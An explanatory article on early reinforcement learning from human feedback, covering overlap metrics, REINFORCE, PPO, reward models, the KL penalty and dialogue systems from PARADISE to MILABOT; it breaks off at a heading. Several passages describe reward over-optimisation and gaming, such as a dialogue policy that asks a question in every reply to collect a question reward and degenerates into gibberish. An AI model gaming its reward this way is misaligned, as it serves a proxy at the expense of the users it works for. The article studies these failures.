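# Training text generators from human ratings: early reinforcement learning from human feedback for dialogue and summarisation

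## How a human judgement becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a text-generating program on people's opinions of its output. People judge replies or summaries that the program has produced, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the program to make texts like the ones they favoured more likely. AI companies now routinely train chat assistants this way. Researchers began trying versions of the method in the late 1990s, first on spoken dialogue systems, then on chatbots, machine translation and automatic summarisation.

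Those attempts raise two practical questions. The first is what researchers should ask people for, whether a score, a choice between texts, a correction, or nothing explicit. The second is how to handle people's disagreements with each other, with their own earlier answers, or with the researchers.

A text generator writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In reinforcement learning, such a generator is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. An *evaluator* is a person who judges the texts, also called a labeler, annotator, rater or crowd worker in some papers. The *reward* is the number the learning algorithm uses as its measure of how good a text was.

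### Why ask people at all

The usual way to train a policy is imitation. The algorithm runs through human-written text and, word by word, raises the probability of the word the author chose. In symbols, it minimises

L = − Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

with one term for each word wₜ, given the words before it. Every term counts the same. Suppose the human summary reads "the firm lost money". A model that puts its probability on "company" instead of "firm" pays the same price as a model that puts it, just as firmly, on "made" instead of "lost", although "company" is harmless and "made" reverses the meaning. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave this as a main reason for turning to human judgement. They added that imitation reproduces the bad examples in a dataset along with the good ones. There is also a mismatch between training and use,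 which Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called exposure bias: during training the model always continues a human's words, but in use it has to continue its own, mistakes included.

Researchers did have a cheap substitute for human opinion. They could score a machine's text by counting the words it shares with a *reference*, a text that a human wrote for the same input. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced the standard score for translation, also called BLEU, as a quick alternative to human evaluations, which could take weeks or months. For each length from one to four words, BLEU calculates the fraction of word sequences in the machine's translation that also occur in a reference. A repeated word counts only up to the highest number of times it appears in any one reference, so "the" repeated seven times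 gets 2/7 for single words, not 7/7, against "The cat is on the mat". The final score is the geometric mean of the four fractions, multiplied by a penalty if the translations are shorter than their references.

ROUGE is the counterpart for summaries. It mainly measures recall, meaning how much of the reference summary appears in the machine's version. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced four variants, which count shared runs of words, word sequences or word pairs. Because ROUGE compares wording, it can score a false summary above an accurate one. For example, if the reference were "police arrest three men", the false summary "police free three men" would contain three of its four words, while the accurate "officers detain trio" would contain none.

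Papineni and colleagues wrote in a footnote that BLEU has to match human judgement only on average over a whole test set, and that it will often differ on individual sentences. This is a problem if BLEU is used as a training signal, because training needs the individual scores.

In dialogue the problem is worse, because so many different replies are acceptable. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a speaker who suggests seeing a movie. The recorded reply turns the idea down, so a reply that accepts it enthusiastically gets a BLEU score of 0. For replies on Twitter, the best overlap score (BLEU on runs of up to two words) had a rank correlation of 0.36 with human judgements, and ROUGE had 0.12. Ratings from two random halves of the human judges correlated at 0.95. On technical-support conversations, none of the automatic scores had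 a statistically significant correlation with the judges' ratings.

Automatic metrics match human judgement a little better for summaries, but only until the summaries get good. Stiennon and colleagues found that evaluators preferred the summary with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time when both came from models trained by imitation. When both came from their model trained on human feedback, the figure fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

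Training directly on an overlap score can raise that score without improving other measures of quality. Ranzato and colleagues trained a headline generator to raise ROUGE, which rose from 13.0 to 16.2, but the model's BLEU score was 5.8, below the 8.2 that imitation alone had reached. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, describes a translation case where reinforcement learning raised BLEU but human evaluation showed no matching gain.

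More recent evidence is more favourable to BLEU. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, took about 900 pairs of chatbot answers that users had already compared and had language models write up to five references for each prompt. The answer with the higher BLEU score was the user's choice 74.2% of the time. Always picking the longer answer would have matched 65.1% of choices, and a large model trained on human preferences matched 75.6% or 77.6% (the paper prints both figures). BLEU's accuracy depended heavily on the references, and with a single reference from a very small model it dropped to 60.9%, worse than choosing by length. Instead of five excellent references per text, early summarisation research had one headline, or the summary that a Reddit user had typed under their own post.

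### From a verdict to a change in the policy

The alternative to counting words has four steps. The policy produces a text, and an evaluator judges it. A *reward model*, trained on many such judgements, then predicts the reward of texts that nobody has judged. Finally, a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy in small increments towards higher reward, makes well-rewarded texts more likely. Researchers first ran all four steps at scale with OpenAI's summarisers of 2019 and 2020.

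The last step is the least obvious. Neural networks normally learn by calculus: the algorithm works out how a tiny change in each parameter would change the score. A person's verdict offers no such derivative. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described a family of algorithms, REINFORCE, that do without it. For a text generator the update is

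Δθ = α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(y|x).

Here x is the input (a post to summarise, say), y is the text the policy π produced, and θ is the policy's parameters. The term ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make y more likely. The reward is r, the baseline b is roughly the expected reward, and α sets the size of the step. The algorithm samples a text, compares its reward with the baseline, and raises or lowers the text's probability in proportion to the difference.

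Williams proved that, on average, updates of this form move the policy towards higher expected reward. The expected reward is Σ π(y) r(y), and its gradient is Σ π(y) r(y) ∇ log π(y), which is an average over texts the policy itself produces. The gradient uses the value of r but not its derivative, so the algorithm works the same way whether a formula or a person supplies the reward. Subtracting a baseline b doesn't change the average and, with a sensible choice of b, makes individual updates less erratic.

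Ranzato and colleagues showed how this affects a single word. Suppose the policy chose a word with probability 0.2, and the finished text beat the baseline by 1. The word's internal score then rises by 0.8 of a step, and every other word's score falls by that word's own probability. If the text had scored 1 below the baseline, these changes would be reversed. The reward comes only at the end, so a clumsy word in a good summary gets credit along with the rest, and it takes many samples to separate the good words from the clumsy ones.

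Reinforcement learning also needs a decent starting point. With a vocabulary of around 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, a policy that starts at random almost never produces anything worth rewarding, and Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in reasonable time. They instead trained the model by imitation first, then applied reinforcement learning to the end of each sentence and extended it backwards a few words at a time. OpenAI's summarisation models also started from models already trained to generate text.

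Those summarisers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a variant that limits how far each update can move the policy. In the version that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues favoured in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), once an output has become about 20% more or less likely than it was before the update, moving its probability further in the same direction brings no gain in the training objective. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and the best result gets 1, this version averaged 0.82, compared with −0.39 for the same algorithm without any limit. In practice, according to *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), PPO also trains a second network, the value function, to estimate how much better than expected an output was. This network serves the same purpose as Williams's baseline.

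### Two ways to fit a reward model

These algorithms need a reward for every text they sample. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) sampled two million texts in a training run but had at most 60,000 human judgements for a task. The reward model therefore scores the texts that people have not judged. How to train it depends on what the evaluators supplied.

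If they gave *ratings*, scores for one text at a time on a fixed scale such as 1 to 5, the natural choice is squared error:

L = (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − r̂ᵢ)²,

where rᵢ is the human rating of text i and r̂ᵢ the model's prediction. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, did this for translations, after adjusting for each evaluator's habits and averaging the ratings of each text. Averaging has a cost that is easy to miss. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the mean, so a text that one person rated 1 and another rated 5 ends up with the same target as a text that both rated 3.

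If evaluators gave *comparisons*, choices of the better of two or more texts, there is no number to predict. The Bradley–Terry model supplies one. It assumes that each text has a reward and that the difference between two rewards fixes how often people prefer one text to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

The loss for one comparison is −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the evaluator's choice. When one text's reward is higher by 1, the predicted probability that the evaluator chooses it is 73%. The loss is then −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the evaluator chooses that text, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the evaluator chooses the other.

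| Reward gap | Predicted preference | Loss if the evaluator agrees | Loss if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The Bradley–Terry loss heavily penalises a wide gap in favour of the text an evaluator rejected, which discourages the model from exaggerating gaps. If 73 out of 100 evaluators prefer A, the average loss is lowest when the gap is almost exactly 1. The loss therefore treats disagreement as a sign that the two texts are close. It gives the same gap whether the texts are nearly equal and every evaluator is a little unsure, or a quarter of the evaluators want a different kind of summary.

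The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change its result, and researchers have to set the zero point themselves. Stiennon and colleagues set the average reward of the human-written reference summaries to 0. Ziegler and colleagues scaled rewards to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the starting model's texts. They also asked evaluators to pick the best of four texts instead of two, so that one reading of the original post covered more candidates. With four texts, the formula has four terms in its denominator.

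### The KL penalty

A reward model is a reasonable guide to texts like those it was trained on. Elsewhere its predictions can be far too high, and an algorithm that searches for high rewards will tend to find those places. Training so hard that the predicted reward keeps rising while people's opinion of the texts falls is called *over-optimisation*. The standard precaution is to charge the policy for moving away from the model it started from:

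R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ).

Here ρ is the starting model and β sets the size of the penalty. If the policy has made a text 100 times more likely than it was under ρ, the penalty is 4.6β, so with β = 0.1, 0.46 is subtracted from the text's reward. Averaged over everything the policy writes, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, hence the name *KL penalty*. Both OpenAI teams used the penalty to keep the policy within the range where the reward model was reliable, and to keep its output varied. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep passages coherent and on topic in tasks where evaluators judged only style.

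The KL penalty is separate from the limit inside PPO. PPO limits how far each update moves the policy from its previous version, but many small updates can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference model throughout training.

With the penalty in place one can write down the best possible policy. Suppose some text had a higher penalised reward R than the others. Then shifting probability towards it would pay, so at the optimum R must be the same for every text the policy can produce. Setting r − β log(π/ρ) equal to a constant and solving for π gives

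π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

The best policy reweights the starting model's probabilities according to reward. With β = 0.5, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies a text's odds against its rival by exp(2), about 7.4. If the starting model gives 80% to a dull summary with reward 0 and 20% to a better one with reward 1, the odds of the better summary rise from 0.25 to 1.85, a probability of about 65%. Both summaries then have a penalised reward of 0.41, so shifting more probability to either one would not raise the average.

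Smaller values of β make the reweighting more extreme. At β = 0.1, which Ziegler and colleagues used for news articles, the multiplier for the same advantage is about 22,000, and small errors in the reward model therefore have large effects. A text to which the starting model gives zero probability stays at zero whatever the value of β. Real training runs do not reach this optimum. On a test task where Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the best attainable reward, their policies were still well short of it after two million samples, though longer training closed most of the gap.

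### Measuring agreement

Whether a human judgement is worth training on depends partly on whether a different person, or the same person a week later, would have made the same judgement.

The simplest measure is the *agreement rate*, the share of items on which two people give the same answer. Interpreting it requires knowing how often people would agree by guessing. Two people choosing at random agree half the time when there are two texts and a quarter of the time when there are four. Ziegler and colleagues reported that they agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way choices. In the later project, Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on 73% of two-way choices. Relative to chance, the two results are nearly the same, since 60% covers 47% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement and 73% covers 46% of it.

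*Krippendorff's alpha* builds in a correction of this kind:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between evaluators, is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. It compares how often they disagree with how often two answers drawn at random from all their answers would differ. For example, if one evaluator answers A, A, B, B on four comparisons and another answers A, A, B, A, they disagree on one in four, or 0.25. Their answers include five As and three Bs, so two random draws would differ 54% of the time, and alpha is 1 − 0.25/0.54, or 0.53. If they instead answer A, A, A, A and A, A, A, B, they still agree 75% of the time. But with seven As and one B, random draws would differ 25% of the time, so alpha is 0. Evaluators who nearly always answer A will often agree,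 whether or not they can tell the texts apart.

For ratings, alpha can use the squared distance between two scores, so that a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts less than one between 1 and 5. This makes alpha sensitive to how generously each person scores. If one evaluator rates three texts 1, 2, 3 and another rates them 3, 4, 5, alpha is 0 even though they rank the texts identically. Subtracting each evaluator's average from their ratings raises alpha to 1.

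Alpha between evaluators doesn't measure how consistent each evaluator is. Measuring that requires showing the same person the same item twice. Kreutzer and colleagues repeated 100 of their 400 pairs of translations, never within the same batch, and computed alpha between each evaluator's first and second answers. For comparisons, evaluators were far from consistent with themselves, with an average alpha of 0.51, but they were less consistent with each other, with an alpha of 0.24.

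The two kinds of disagreement need different remedies. If an evaluator changes their choice when shown the same pair again, they are unsure or careless, and collecting more judgements per text will average out these errors. But if two evaluators consistently disagree because one wants a summary to be complete and the other wants it short, more judgements won't resolve the disagreement, and somebody has to decide what a good summary is.

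## Dialogue systems that learned from user scores, 1997 to 2017

Some of the first systems to learn from people's opinions were telephone services that let callers find a train, a restaurant or an email by voice. Evaluators were easy to find because designers could ask callers at the end how the call had gone. The policy chose between moves that a designer had scripted, such as asking an open question or checking that it had heard a town's name correctly, and the systems seldom composed their own sentences.

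### Predicting satisfaction from the record of a call

Designers first needed a way to tell which of two systems was better. One train-timetable service of the mid-1990s repeated each detail back to the caller and waited for a yes or no. A rival slipped the check into its next question. The first completed more tasks, but its calls were about twice as long, and nobody knew which of the two mattered more to callers. Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed in 1997 to let the callers' own satisfaction decide:

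performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ).

The symbol κ (kappa) stands for task success, measured by how often the details exchanged in the call match those the task required, with the same kind of correction for chance as Krippendorff's alpha. Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or of repairs to misunderstandings. N puts every quantity on a common scale by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Callers fill in a satisfaction survey, and linear regression finds the weights α and wᵢ that best predict their answers.

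Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for 16 callers. Regression gave task success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78, and together they accounted for 92% of the variation in satisfaction. The system with the lower task success scored higher overall because its callers needed an average of 10 repair utterances, compared with 27 for the other system.

Once the weights are known, the formula can estimate satisfaction without a survey, which makes it an early reward model. Walker (2011), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, first published in 2000, used it this way for her system ELVIS, which read out email over the phone. In 219 calls, 73 people tried ELVIS while it chose at random between conversation styles, and they answered nine questions about it after each call. The fitted formula depended most on how well ELVIS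 had recognised speech and on whether callers believed they had finished the task. It accounted for 39% of the variation in satisfaction, far less than in the invented example. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* also found that speech recognition contributed most in real calls to TOOT, another train-timetable system, followed by task success and elapsed time.

The formula gives one number per call, so the learning algorithm has to work out which choices deserve the credit. Walker used Q-learning, which calculates a value Q for each action a in each state s of the conversation, working backwards from the end:

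Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′|s, a) · max Q(s′, a′).

The sum runs over the states s′ that could come next, and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. The value of an action is therefore the average value of what it leads to, assuming the system takes the best action at each later step. The probabilities P come from counting what happened in the recorded calls, and the value of the final state is the satisfaction that the formula predicts.

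The learned policy told callers their options instead of letting them take the initiative. Six new users made 18 calls to it, and their average satisfaction was 31.7 on a scale from 8 to 40, compared with 27.5 in the training calls (p = 0.047, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 5% of the time). The gain is uncertain because only six people made the test calls, and training calls in the same directive style had already averaged 28.9. A formula fitted to one group of callers may also fail on another. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that a PARADISE model fitted to novices could not predict the scores of experienced users.

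### More completed tasks, no happier callers

In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2011, first published in 2002), Singh, Litman and colleagues used a simpler reward to train NJFun, a system that suggested things to do in New Jersey. NJFun had to get an activity, a place and a time of day from each caller. The reward was 1 if it searched its database for exactly the three specified in the caller's assigned task, and −1 otherwise. Callers also rated each call good, so-so or bad, but these ratings were not used in training.

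The policy determined how open a question to ask and whether to confirm an answer. Singh and colleagues reduced the history of a call to seven variables, such as the speech recogniser's confidence and the number of times the system had already asked. That left 42 situations with two options each, and so 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies. During training, NJFun chose between the options at random. The 311 calls from 54 AT&T employees were enough because the algorithm only had to estimate the value of each option in each situation, not try every policy. The same backward calculation then produced a policy that opened with "How may I help you?" and moved to narrower questions if that failed.

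In 124 calls from 21 new callers, NJFun completed 64% of tasks, up from 52% in training (p = 0.059). Callers' average rating, on a scale from −1 to 1, went from 0.18 to 0.11, a change well within chance. Their answers about ease of use and willingness to use the system again did not change significantly either. Completion improved only after callers had some practice. It rose from 46% to 69% from the third task on and fell from 66% to 55% on the first two tasks, though that fall could be chance.

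NJFun got better at what Singh and colleagues rewarded, but its callers were no more satisfied. This is a reason to use callers' opinions as the reward instead, if the opinions are reliable enough.

### Asking only when the answer is in doubt

Task completion is also hard to measure outside an experiment, because the designers don't know what the caller wanted. They can ask whether the call succeeded, but *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) describes several problems with this. Real callers often don't want to stay on the line to give feedback, and paid ones answer carelessly or forget parts of their task. In one example, a caller who was supposed to get a restaurant's phone number and address got only the phone number and still reported success.

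Su and colleagues' system recommended restaurants in Cambridge, and its reward was 20 for a successful call and minus 1 for every turn. To judge success, they trained a reward model alongside the policy. A neural network compressed each call into 64 numbers. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, then used similar earlier calls to estimate the probability that the caller would report success. After the first 50 calls, the system asked the caller whether the call had succeeded only if this probability lay between 15% and 85%. Otherwise it used the model's prediction to set the reward. The model also allowed for wrong answers, so one odd answer did not outweigh the pattern in similar calls.

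Paid callers trained three policies this way, with 850 calls each. The system asked for feedback in 454 of the 2,550 calls, or 18%. In the last 350 calls of each run, callers reported success 90.9% of the time, compared with 87.1% for policies trained by asking for feedback after every call. Su and colleagues attributed the difference to the fact that their model allowed for wrong answers. An older way to handle wrong answers was to discard any call where the caller's answer contradicted the record of the task. That method took about 700 calls to obtain 500 usable ones, and its success rate at that stage was 85.0%, compared with 91.7% for the new method.

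When the model relied on its own prediction, it recognised only 52% of the 204 calls that callers considered failures, and rewarded the rest as successes. These results also measure success by what callers reported. Allowing for random mistakes does not help when many callers make the same one, such as forgetting to ask for the address.

### Choosing among candidate replies

Small talk, unlike a call about restaurants, has no outcome that researchers can check. In September 2016 Amazon announced the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams built chatbots that could discuss films, sport, politics and similar topics with Alexa users. At the end of a conversation, users were invited to rate from 1 to 5 stars how they felt about speaking with the chatbot again, according to *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018). Answering was optional, and each team could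 use its own chatbot's scores for development, according to *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020).

MILABOT, the University of Montreal's entry, learned from these scores and from a much larger set of crowd ratings. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes how the system combined 22 sources of replies, including hand-written templates, a search engine and neural networks that retrieved comments from Reddit. When a user mentioned having two rabbits, the candidate replies included a fact about what male rabbits are called, a cheerful remark that two is a good number, and "bye doggie". A policy chose among the candidates, except for a few questions with fixed answers, such as the chatbot's name.

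To train the policy, Serban and colleagues recruited evaluators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each evaluator saw up to four utterances from a real conversation, with four candidate replies side by side, and scored each reply from 1 (inappropriate) to 5 (excellent). This produced 199,678 labels. Each label rates a single reply, but evaluators almost certainly compared the four replies because they saw them together.

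After reviewing the labels, Serban and colleagues thought the evaluators had been too generous to generic replies. A reply such as "I don't know" may be acceptable once, but it becomes tiresome when a chatbot keeps using it. They therefore lowered every 5 to a 4 for four sources that mostly gave generic replies, and took a point off any reply made up entirely of very common words. They also capped one source's scores at 2 because of a software bug. The evaluators had judged whether a reply suited the conversation in front of them, while the researchers cared about the effect of repeating such replies over a whole conversation, so the high scores for generic replies were not necessarily mistakes.

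A neural network then learned to predict the labels from 1,458 features of the conversation and the candidate. It gave a probability to each of the five labels, and the candidate's score was the average of the labels weighted by those probabilities. On labels kept out of training, the predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.40 with the evaluators' scores. Their mean squared error was 1.10, compared with 1.30 for always predicting the average.

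About 8% of the replies this network chose were labelled "excellent", more than twice the share for replies chosen by simple rules. But 46% were poor or very poor. Some of those failures were unavoidable because none of the sources had offered a good reply.

### One score for a whole conversation

The crowd evaluators were not the people MILABOT was meant to please. Serban and colleagues therefore fitted a second reward model to the scores that Alexa users gave at the end of their conversations. They had 4,340 scored conversations, and they used each conversation's score as the target for every reply in it:

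L = Σ (g(hₜ, aₜ) − R)².

R is the user's score for the conversation, and g is the model's prediction from the history hₜ and the reply aₜ at turn t. The sum runs over all turns of all conversations. If a user gives a 2 to a conversation with nineteen good replies and one bad one, the model's target is 2 for all twenty. Separating good replies from bad ones takes many conversations. Serban and colleagues had so few that they used only 23 features and averaged five linear regressions.

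On held-out conversations, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.19 with users' scores and a squared error of 0.96, barely better than the 0.99 from always guessing the mean score.

Serban and colleagues blamed the small dataset and the noise in the scores. One misunderstanding at the end can ruin the score of a conversation that had gone well. Most conversations contained several speech recognition errors, which frustrate users regardless of which reply the policy picks. Scores can also depend on the user's mood, whether the user is a child or an adult, and whether they want to play a game.

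Users who never gave a score probably liked the chatbot less, so leaving them out makes it look better than it was. But their absence doesn't explain the weak correlation, because every test conversation had a score too.

More data seems to help. *Conversational AI* (2018), Amazon's report on the competition, describes a model trained on 60,000 scored conversations. The model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.352 with users' scores. It also used features of the whole conversation, so the size of the dataset may not account for all of the difference.

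The MILABOT team described its choice of data as a trade-off between bias and variance. Crowd scores were plentiful and applied to single replies, so a model trained on them was fairly stable (low variance). But they recorded a bystander's opinion of one reply, not a user's satisfaction with the conversation (bias). Users' scores measured that satisfaction, but the team had only a few thousand of them, and much of the variation in those scores was unrelated to the choice of replies.

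### Learning from recorded conversations

The MILABOT team used users' scores most directly in a version of REINFORCE. The basic algorithm is designed to learn from texts produced by the current policy, but MILABOT's scored conversations came from earlier versions of the system. Learning from another policy's choices is called *off-policy* learning, and it needs a correction. The standard correction is an *importance weight*, which is the probability that the new policy would make the recorded choices divided by the probability that the old policy would.

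Strictly, the weight should cover every reply up to the current turn, which means multiplying one ratio per turn. The product can become enormous. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of ten replies, the weight is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and one conversation can drown out hundreds of others. Serban and colleagues truncated the product to the ratio for the current reply, which in this example is 2:

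Δθ ∝ [π(aₜ|hₜ) / π_old(aₜ|hₜ)] · rₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ|hₜ).

This makes the updates much steadier but also biases them, because the shortened weight doesn't account for whether the new policy would have reached that point in the conversation.

The team also had to turn one score R into a reward rₜ for each of a conversation's T turns. Each reply earned R/T, or 0 if the user's next remark was negative in tone. The zero reward was an early use of users' reactions as a training signal. In a ten-turn conversation with a score of 4, for instance, each reply earns 0.4 unless it provokes a negative remark.

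Dividing the score by the number of turns favours replies from short conversations. A reply in a 40-turn conversation with a score of 4 earns 0.1, while a reply in a 5-turn conversation with a score of 2 earns 0.4, so the update reinforces the reply from the lower-scoring conversation more strongly. The rewards are also never negative, and the formula subtracts no baseline, so even a reply from a conversation that scored 1 has its probability pushed up slightly. Bad replies become rarer only because better ones get larger pushes. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2018) gives a simpler update in which every reply earns the full score R. This removes the effect of length but still leaves every reward positive.

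### Practising in a simulated conversation

Serban and colleagues also tried a compromise between the two kinds of data, letting the policy practise in a simulation so that it could learn to plan several turns ahead without relying on a few thousand noisy scores. Because a program that could write realistic user remarks would be about as hard to build as the chatbot itself, they simulated only the outline of a conversation: which of ten types the user's last remark belonged to (such as a greeting or a request), whether its tone was positive, neutral or negative, and whether it consisted only of very common words. This gives 60 possible states.

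A simulated turn begins with a recorded conversation, drawn at random from those whose last remark fits the current state. The policy chooses a reply, and the model trained on crowd scores gives it a reward between −2 and 2. Small neural networks, trained on recorded conversations, then predict what type of remark the user would make next. The simulator draws another recorded conversation that fits the prediction and repeats the process. Only the predicted type of remark carries over between turns, so the topic can change abruptly, for example from rabbits to elections.

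The policy learned through Q-learning, as in ELVIS, but received a reward at every turn. The simulation used no user scores, so the policy was still learning to earn high ratings from the crowd evaluators. The simulation added a penalty for replies that tend to lead to bad turns later. But the team discounted later rewards by at least half for each turn of delay, so a reward three turns away counted for an eighth of its value or less. Even in the simulation, the Q-learning policy earned an average reward of −0.15 per reply, the same as the crowd-trained policy it started from.

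### Crowd scores and live tests

On the held-out crowd labels, the three main policies were nearly tied. Replies chosen by the crowd-trained policy averaged 2.63, those chosen by off-policy REINFORCE 2.61 and those chosen by Q-learning 2.64, each give or take about 0.04. A simple rule that used Amazon's question-answering service when it had a reply, and otherwise a template chatbot called Alicebot, averaged 2.25. This gap may overstate the trained policies' advantage, because the researchers had lowered the top labels of some sources, including Alicebot.

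Although their scores were tied, the two methods behaved in clearly different ways. REINFORCE strongly favoured Alicebot's safe, generic replies, while Q-learning more often chose newspaper comments and search results, which had more content but could derail a conversation.

In the live tests, Serban and colleagues randomly assigned Alexa users to policies and counted only first-time users' scores. The first test, in late July and early August 2017, compared six policies, and the next two compared only Q-learning and REINFORCE. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

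| Live test in 2017 | Scores per policy | Q-learning | Off-policy REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July to 6 August | about 200 | 3.15 ± 0.20 | 2.86 ± 0.21 |
| 6 to 15 August | about 600 | 2.92 ± 0.12 | 3.06 ± 0.12 |
| 15 to 21 August | about 300 | 3.06 ± 0.17 | 3.03 ± 0.18 |

Q-learning won the first test by a statistically significant margin, but neither of the later differences was significant. Serban and colleagues suggested that the audience had changed, because fewer children used the chatbot as the school year began and more users had already tried its rivals. They also acknowledged that the tests might have been too small. Chance is the simpler explanation. Weighted by the number of scores, the average across the three tests was 3.00 for Q-learning and 3.02 for REINFORCE. For its headline result, the team compared Q-learning's 3.15 with an average of 2.92 for all teams in the semi-finals,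 but Q-learning itself scored 2.92 in the second test.

The other results from the first test give little support to learning from end-of-conversation scores through a reward model. The simple rule scored 2.86, level with REINFORCE. REINFORCE scored 2.84 when it used the second reward model's predictions in place of the users' own scores. The crowd-trained policy scored 2.80, and a version of it adjusted to match the second reward model scored 2.74. These differences are too small to rank the policies, but in the simulation the adjustment lowered the average reward per reply from −0.15 to −0.73, close to the −0.87 for choosing at random. Some drop was likely because the simulation's rewards came from the crowd-trained model, but one this large suggests that adjusting to the weak reward model erased much of what the policy had learned about sensible replies.

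Users' scores were too noisy even to compare finished policies. The confidence intervals imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1 between two policies, the team would have needed about 3,500 scores per policy, nearly six times as many as in its largest test.

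## Learning from reactions and corrections instead of scores, 2016 to 2020

People who chat with a program rarely grade it, and a single score at the end of a conversation doesn't show which replies led to it. Between 2016 and 2020, several teams tried to train programs on what users typed during the conversation. A user who laughs, writes "what?" or supplies the right answer gives feedback on a particular reply without having to rate it.

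### Rewards calculated after the conversation

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) describe a website where people could chat with more than 40 dialogue models of different designs, trained to imitate film scripts or Reddit conversations. Users could click an arrow to vote any reply up or down. The instructions asked them to vote, but they did so too rarely to provide a good training signal.

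The team instead calculated rewards from the text of 14,232 recorded exchanges, using signs of a good conversation that psychologists and other chatbot researchers had proposed:

- how positive the user's message was, according to a model trained to predict emojis in tweets, and whether the user's mood improved over the conversation
- how often the user typed "ha"
- how long the conversation lasted, and how many words the user typed
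- how close the chatbot's reply was in meaning to the user's message
- whether the reply contained a question word and a question mark

The total reward gave these signals roughly equal weight. The policy could earn the reward for questions without pleasing anybody.

The rewards came from recorded conversations, so the team could devise a new reward and train on it without holding more conversations. Training was *offline*, meaning that the policy learned only from a fixed set of recordings, so the researchers could check its behaviour before any users talked to it.

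### Why Q-learning overrates untested replies

MILABOT chose among finished replies, but these policies wrote their own, one word at a time, from a vocabulary of 20,000. They learned by Q-learning, as in ELVIS, with the conversation so far as the state s and the next word as the action a:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′).

The factor γ, which was 0.5, reduces the value of rewards that come after the immediate reward r.

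The problem comes from taking the maximum. Most words never appear in most contexts in the recordings, so the network's estimates for them are partly guesswork, and taking the maximum favours overestimates. Suppose all 20,000 words are actually worth 0, and the estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will then be about 4. A policy that could talk to people would try the overrated word, get a poor reaction and lower its estimate, but an offline policy never gets that correction. The error also spreads, because each estimate is used to calculate the estimate for the word before it.

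Q-learning without safeguards produced gibberish. The policy put a question in every reply, which earned the reward for questions, and kept generating phrases such as "where did you say to me?" up to the 30-token limit.

The main remedy was a KL penalty towards the pretrained model, similar to the one OpenAI used for its summarisers. It changes the reward for each word to

r/c + log p(a|s) − log π(a|s),

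where p is the pretrained model's probability for the word and π is the policy's. The log p term makes improbable words expensive. Multiplying the expression by c gives r − c · log(π/p), so c does the same job as β in the earlier formula for the KL penalty.

In one version, called Ψ-learning, the team also replaced the maximum with a sum over all possible next words, log Σ exp Ψ(s′, a′). Each Ψ value already includes log p, so unlikely words barely affect the sum. If the pretrained model gives a word a probability of one in a million, overestimating its value by 4 makes almost no difference.

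The other remedy used dropout, which switches off random parts of a neural network. Jaques and colleagues ran the network five times with different parts switched off and kept the lowest of the five estimates. For a familiar word, the estimates might range from 1.9 to 2.1, so the lowest is close to the rest. For an unfamiliar word, they might range from −1 to 5, and the word then counts as −1.

### The penalty limited the damage

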